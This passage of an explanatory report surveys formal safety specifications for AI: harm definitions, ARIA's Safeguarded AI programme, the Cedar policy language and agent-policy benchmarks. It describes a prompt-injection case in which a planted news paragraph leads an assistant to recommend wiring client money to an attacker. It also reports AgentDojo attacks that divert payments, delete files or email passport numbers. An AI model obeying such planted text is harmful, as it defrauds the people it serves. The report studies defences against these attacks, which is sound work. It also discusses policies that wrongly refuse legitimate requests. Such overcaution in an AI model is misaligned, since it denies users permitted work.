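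*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) goes further and leaves the definition of harm out of the mathematics. The designers can describe a harmful event H in ordinary language, and the theorems hold for any event they choose. The system estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of H compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α. It can also consider several interpretations of the description, which allows it to be cautious when the wording is ambiguous.

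Measuring the change in log-odds can make a small increase in probability count for more than a large one. An answer that raises the chance of H from one in a billion to one in 100 million increases the log-odds by about 2.3, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only about 0.8. With α set to 1, the system would withhold the first answer and release the second. The paper defines a separate threshold for the remaining risk of the whole system, which could deal with the second case. Giving no answer is the default action, so refusing to help never counts as harmful.

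Another kind of proxy protects *boundaries*. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in a series of essays that began in 2022. Living things and organisations keep an inside separate from an outside, as a cell does with its membrane, a person with their skin and a company with its access controls. A specification could forbid an AI system to break through these boundaries without saying what is good for whoever is inside. One mathematical version requires that:

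given the present state of the inside and the boundary, the state of the outside tells you nothing more about what the inside will do next.

The outside can affect the inside only through the boundary. Information theory can measure in bits any influence that bypasses the boundary, so a specification could set a limit on it. The proposal to let a system send a person fewer than N bits similarly limits the flow of information. Ammann's test for whether a virus can enter a cell applies to a physical boundary, the cell membrane.

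A boundary-based definition handles some of the hard cases well. The first thief crosses Bob's boundary regardless of what the second would have done. Keeping one's own golf clubs crosses nobody's boundary. The definition also accommodates consent, because a patient who agrees to surgery opens the boundary to the surgeon.

But the rule is both too strict and too weak. It forbids pulling an unconscious person from a river unless someone adds an exception for emergencies. It also permits diverting the river that supplies a town's water, unless the town's boundary includes the river, in which case someone has to decide what else the boundary includes. The rule handles manipulation worst. Words reach people through their eyes and ears, which are part of the boundary, so a manipulative speech can comply as fully as an honest one.

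### What people still have to supply

The formal definitions leave these choices to whoever applies them:

| Input | Beckers and colleagues | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Variables, available options and equations | The same, with probabilities |
| Utility | A number for each outcome | The same |
| Basis for comparison | A default utility | A default action or policy |
| Further choices | Probability weights, protected groups, α and β | Causal paths to count, harm aversion λ |

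More recent work needs similar inputs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies definitions of harm to an AI system's internal model of the world. It takes a case where a baseline decision had a harmless outcome and considers what would have happened under a different decision, according to that model. Someone has to choose the baseline and specify which outcomes are harmful.

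The guaranteed safe AI framework, whose proponents sketch a definition of harm along these lines, already requires a world model, so the causal model may not be much extra work. Experiments can improve the causal model, and AI systems can help build it. But Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm probably takes time exponential in the number of variables. They expect most practical models to be small, but Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple drug model allows infinitely many doses, so nobody could check every alternative.

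Utilities are partly a matter of fact, since people can report what they prefer, but someone must decide whose preferences count. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a parent who refuses a child ice cream, which may be a harm according to the child's utility but not the parent's.

Defaults are probably the hardest to supply. Each example in these papers needs only a single number, but Beckers and colleagues note that in general the default depends on the context. An AI assistant with users worldwide would need defaults that reflect where waiters expect tips, what patients in each hospital can expect, and which favours friends owe each other. Cyc's builders spent decades writing down this kind of everyday knowledge. Language models already have much of it and could supply a suitable default in most situations, but a proof that the system causes no harm would then cover only harm as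 defined by those defaults.

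## Writing specifications for AI systems today: Safeguarded AI and agent policies

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, who co-led *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it to try out that paper's framework on real systems such as power grids. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) wanted to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The evidence would be a tool that let experts who are not mathematicians model and specify their own systems.

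Dalrymple called the planned workflow a "gatekeeper":

1. Domain experts and AI assistants build a world model, a safety specification and a measure of how well the system does its job.
2. People audit the model and the specification.
3. An AI system trains a controller for the task and searches for a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A proof checker accepts or rejects the proof, and only an accepted controller goes into use.
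5. While the controller runs, software compares incoming data with the world model. A backup controller takes over if the software cannot verify that the main one is safe.

ARIA pays mathematicians to design a general modelling framework in which experts can define the kinds of things they need to describe, much as differential equations can describe both planets and epidemics. Dalrymple did not want humans to hard-code the content of the modelling language, "as the pioneers of good old-fashioned AI imagined". Cyc's builders had tried to list the kinds of things in the world. ARIA's approach avoids one enormous knowledge base, but someone still has to supply the content for each application.

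Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. Doing nothing is the kind of default action that Richens and colleagues use, but it would be a poor choice for a power grid. If nobody else is balancing the grid, doing nothing causes a blackout. A careless controller that causes the same blackout harms only people who would have been harmed anyway, so it meets the specification. The experts would have to choose another default, such as the control system the grid already uses.

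### Eighty interviews

ARIA's original application areas included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that this part of the programme had nine teams. Dalrymple planned for the first application teams to draft models and specifications by hand, because the tools did not exist yet.

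One of these teams, led by the start-up HASH, studied the supply of medicines. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's overview page, the team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes those people described. Knowledge engineers did very similar work on a smaller scale. PUFF's engineers needed one lung specialist, but HASH's team needed many people because no single person knows a whole supply chain.

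The experts have an easier task than MYCIN's specialists in one respect, because they can leave their planning skill tacit. A planner can say that a hospital must never run out of insulin without explaining how to prevent it, since the AI system works that out itself. But the world model still needs facts that planners may not think to mention, such as a supplier that always delivers late in August. If the model omits this, the hospital may run out despite a proof that it never will.

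ARIA has recognised the problem of tacit knowledge. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, calls for tools that help people state their goals and assumptions even when the knowledge is "tacit, partial, or held across multiple parties". Other tools would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. This should help, since MYCIN's specialists judged rules better when they looked at particular cases. An AI system can produce such cases far faster than a knowledge engineer, though any case that neither the system nor the expert comes up with will go unexamined.

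Dalrymple also set conditions for a suitable application. Scientists should already broadly agree on how the system works, and small differences in its starting state should not make its behaviour unpredictable. These conditions, like the advice from builders of expert systems, exclude the hardest problems, so success with a supply chain would be little evidence that the approach could handle harms that nobody understands well.

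### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA changed the programme twice. It had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, but it cancelled the award in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected and that many of the required abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA redirected the money to the programme's tools for modelling, specification, proof and human review.

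ARIA then cancelled the next round of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. Existing projects could run to their planned end. Ammann, who had helped run the programme, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. The revised thesis also says timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

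The first change is weak evidence that specification will remain difficult after proofs become easy to produce. ARIA stopped funding abilities it expected AI companies to develop anyway, but the tools it funded instead include software for storing and checking proofs. ARIA attributes the second change to the urgent threat from AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws, rather than to the difficulty of specifying power grids.

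Still, the new subject, cybersecurity, is easier to specify. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, argues that attacks carried out purely by sending data to a computer have a bounded range of possible effects, which engineers can in principle describe completely. The call excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people, misconfigured systems or compromised suppliers. It estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost untouched.

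Small technical teams write the specifications in this part of the programme. They can consult organisations that run critical infrastructure, whose knowledge ARIA considers essential to getting specifications right. Each team works in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent "red team" to attack it, and one to review the results. The red team is included partly because a specification may be incomplete, as ARIA acknowledges in the call. ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can look for gaps.

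One of the call's suggested projects shows how easily a gap can appear. WireGuard is software for building private networks across the internet, and the project would verify the program that tells each device which others it may contact. The call's draft specification requires that only authorised devices can reach each other, including after someone changes the access policy or revokes a device. In simplified form:

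for all devices x and y, at all times: IF x can reach y, THEN the access policy permits it.

A network that connects nobody satisfies this rule. Elsewhere the call requires *exactly* the connections that the policy authorises, so the rule would also have to hold in the other direction. Someone also has to decide how much delay "at all times" allows, because a revoked device may be offline when the policy changes, and its neighbours may take a few seconds to receive the update. The proof also takes the access policy as given, so it would not reveal that an administrator had authorised the wrong laptop.

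By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects. If the first teams started on 1 September as planned, they had completed only one cycle by the end of November. The theory teams aim to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of their projects as closed and others as active. HASH's library and models exist, but there is not yet a demonstration of the kind Dalrymple originally planned, in which an AI system outperforms existing methods in a physical domain and comes with a safety guarantee.

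Ammann (2026) writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter encouraging people to apply, that getting specifications and their assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

### How a policy language decides a request

One aim of the eight projects is to contain AI agents, and software companies already do a simpler version of this. An agent acts by calling tools, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file. A *run-time policy* is a set of formal rules that a separate program checks before each call goes ahead. The program does not need to predict the call's effects, so it requires no world model, but the guarantee covers only the calls themselves.

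Cedar, a policy language that Amazon developed for controlling access to computer systems, is a common choice. A request names who wants to act, what they want to do and what they want to do it to. Suppose a company has two rules for an assistant:

PERMIT the assistant to draft an email IF the recipient is a client.

FORBID anyone to draft an email IF it includes a confidential file.

Cedar allows a request only if at least one PERMIT rule matches and no FORBID rule does.

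| Request | PERMIT matches? | FORBID matches? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email to a client | Yes | No | Allow |
| Draft an email to a client with a confidential file | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Draft an email to a stranger | No | No | Refuse |
| Delete a client's record | No | No | Refuse |

Cedar refuses the request to delete records because no rule mentions deleting them. It always forbids an action that no rule mentions, which settles the question that made "unless" awkward in the British Nationality Act. *Brain API* (2026) points out that a system with the same rules that allowed everything by default would permit any action the FORBID rules did not cover.

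In Cedar, a FORBID rule also always overrides a PERMIT rule, whereas Catala would report a conflict. Cedar's method suits a program that has to decide immediately, but if someone writes a FORBID rule too broadly, Cedar refuses legitimate requests without warning that two rules conflict.

### A planted news item

In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) describe an attack that such rules would miss. An imagined financial firm uses an AI assistant to prepare client briefings. The assistant can read client records, market data and a news service, but it can only draft emails for a manager to review. An attacker publishes a news story that is accurate on the surface but includes a paragraph telling any AI assistant that summarises it to recommend that the client immediately wire money to a certain account. The assistant adds the recommendation to its draft. The manager, who has trusted the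 assistant for four months, sends the email with minor edits, and the client's money is gone before the firm notices.

The assistant did only what it had permission to do, which was to draft an email to a client. Kumar and Jha argue that the firm lacked a rule allowing news to inform a summary but not to produce recommendations to act. They call it a two-line rule that software could check while the assistant runs. It might look like this:

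for every passage p in a draft: IF p comes from the news service, THEN p does not recommend an action.

The two halves of this rule need very different checks. Software can record where data came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a system called FORGE that keeps a graph of an agent's events and what each one depended on. Its rules can follow a chain of any length, even across several agents and tools:

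x is from the news IF the news service supplied x.

x is from the news IF x depends on y AND y is from the news.

Software can apply these rules exactly, but they test for something slightly different from what the firm cares about. A language model reads the news story and the client's file together, and the record cannot show which of them led to a particular sentence. The cautious solution is to treat everything the assistant writes after reading the story as coming from the news, but then the rule also blocks a recommendation that the manager asked for.

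No such record can show whether a passage recommends an action. "Wire the money today" clearly does. "The company urges shareholders to accept the offer" reports somebody else's recommendation, and a good briefing may need to include it. "Clients who moved their money before Friday avoided the charge" recommends nothing but could have the same effect. A learned classifier would have to label these sentences, so a proof would cover only what the classifier labels a recommendation, as at Level 4 of the scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. An attacker can also keep rewording the planted paragraph until the classifier misses it.

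The firm could instead use a narrower rule:

| Rule | What software must judge | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations from the news | Where text came from, and what counts as a recommendation | Misses disguised advice and may block legitimate advice |
| No account numbers except those in the firm's own records | Whether two numbers match | Misses a request to phone the attacker |
| No drafts after reading the news | Whether the assistant has read any news | Makes the assistant useless for news briefings |

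The rule about account numbers would have stopped this theft without anyone having to define "recommendation", and it is probably the best place for the firm to start. But someone would have had to imagine the theft to write the rule, and the next attacker may ask for something other than a bank transfer.

### The missing layer

Kumar and Jha use the example to argue that AI safety lacks a mature discipline of specification. They divide oversight of an AI system into five layers: observing what it does, specifying what it should do, controlling its actions, evaluating it, and calling in people when something goes wrong. The other four layers depend on specification, since monitoring requires criteria for what to flag and evaluation requires criteria for which results are acceptable.

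They find four things missing from the specification layer:

- **A shared vocabulary.** Teams call similar things policies, constitutions, rules or invariants.
- **Design principles.** Database designers can say what makes a design good before anyone builds it, but authors of AI specifications have no agreed answer.
- **Standards for combining specifications.** A team cannot automatically merge a Cedar policy with the written principles that another team used to train a model.
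- **Governance.** Engineers often change an agent's instructions informally, without review or a record of versions.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Kumar and Jha looked at a selection of existing systems and left a structured survey for later. They also overstate the gap by saying the specification layer has none of the four, since they praise Cedar for its exact meaning, its rules for combining policies and its careful management of versions. It would be more accurate to say that these things exist for access control but are mostly missing for rules about what an agent may say or recommend. A common vocabulary for such rules would help teams reuse each other's work, but they would still have to decide what counts as a recommendation.

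Kumar and Jha are building a prototype, CARMA, for agents that load data into company databases. An expert writes a rule, and CARMA turns it into a check on every change the agent tries to make. One of their sample rules requires each customer to have exactly one current record. If the rule covers only customers still in the table, an agent can satisfy it by deleting them all.

Kumar and Jha chose databases because engineers had already worked out most of the rules informally over several decades. CARMA is therefore a fair test of turning known rules into code, but an easy test of working out what the rules should be. As of July 2026, they had implemented the specification language, decision record and version management, but nobody had independently validated these parts. They were still working on detecting conflicts between specifications and defending against a hostile agent. They report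 no measured results and expect to release a first full version within a year.

### Policies drafted from prose

Other groups have measured how well agent policies work. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office software while exposed to text planted to hijack it. *AgentCap* (2026) counts 97 ordinary tasks and 949 that include an attack in the current version.

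*NOMOS* (2026) translates written policies into formal rules that check each tool call. Without the rules, attacks on agents based on the Gemma and Llama models succeeded 44% to 47% of the time in banking and 59% to 71% in Slack. With the rules, no malicious call that changed anything went through in AgentDojo's tests of either setting. In the travel tasks, one attack got past the rules with Gemma and two with Llama.

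These failures had different causes. One attack added an event to the user's calendar. It succeeded against both models because the formal rule was weaker than the sentence it translated, and a more faithful translation would have stopped it. In the other attack, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The written policy did not forbid this, so even a perfect translation would have allowed it.

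AgentDojo also did not count some harmful actions as successful attacks. In the banking tasks, planted text diverted payments to people the user had paid before. In the office tasks, the agent based on Llama carried out an attacker's deletions in nine cases. The figures of zero therefore depend partly on how the benchmark defines a successful attack. A rule that allowed only account numbers already on record would also have permitted the diverted payments.

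A policy can block every attack by refusing everything, so researchers also need to measure how often it refuses legitimate requests. *Brain API* translated Cedar's published example policies into its own simpler rule language and compared the two systems' decisions on 81 requests. They agreed on 78, or 96%. However, Cedar refused 71 of the requests, so a program that always refused would have scored 88%. The requests that Cedar allowed matter more to users trying to get work done. There were only ten of these, and the translated rules wrongly refused three.

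*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports a better balance in a small test with 20 prompts. Its policies blocked all the malicious calls they targeted. They also helped an agent under attack choose the right tool more often, because the agent could read the reason for a refusal and try something else.

Several newer systems check for both kinds of mistake while a language model drafts the policy. *AutoCedar* (2026) first turns each written requirement into a "floor", a set of requests that the policy must allow, or a "ceiling", a limit on what it may allow. A verifier then rejects any draft that violates a floor or ceiling. If a floor and a ceiling conflict, the system sends the problem back for review instead of silently letting Cedar's FORBID rule take precedence. The floors rule out a policy that refuses everything, but if the model misinterprets a requirement, the floor will be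 wrong.

*VeriGuard* (2025) has a similar weakness because it generates both a policy and the conditions for checking it from the same written request. The proof shows only that the policy meets the conditions, so a misunderstanding of the request that affects both will go unnoticed.

*ActGov* (2026) revises its rules from cases instead. Its language model loosens rules that block ordinary tasks and adds conditions after attacks get through. Like ripple-down rules, this method adds a missing rule only after something has gone wrong. A solver checks that each revision preserves certain fixed safety properties, which somebody has to choose beforehand.

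*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that, in a medical setting, automatic translation into Cedar covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules did. Coverage was a problem for hand-coding mainly because it took so much labour, which automatic translation has clearly reduced.

Figures for the remaining human effort are much harder to find. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, aim to reduce the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Experts supply goals and principles in ordinary language, and a language model breaks them into conditions and writes formal rules. Software then checks the rules for contradictions and unsafe results. They tried this on two driving scenarios, too few to show how much expert time it saves. Experts would still need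 to read the output. In one example, the model merged "driver maintains control of the vehicle" with "driver is aware of surrounding traffic" into a single condition. A driver can easily do one without the other, and later steps that test whether each condition is necessary can no longer test them separately.

Organisations also spend time approving policies. Kumar and Jha's sample specification for an assistant that suggests drug doses belongs to a clinical safety committee, and each new version needs approval from the medical director and the head of information security. A language model could draft a new version in minutes, but both approvers would still have to read it.
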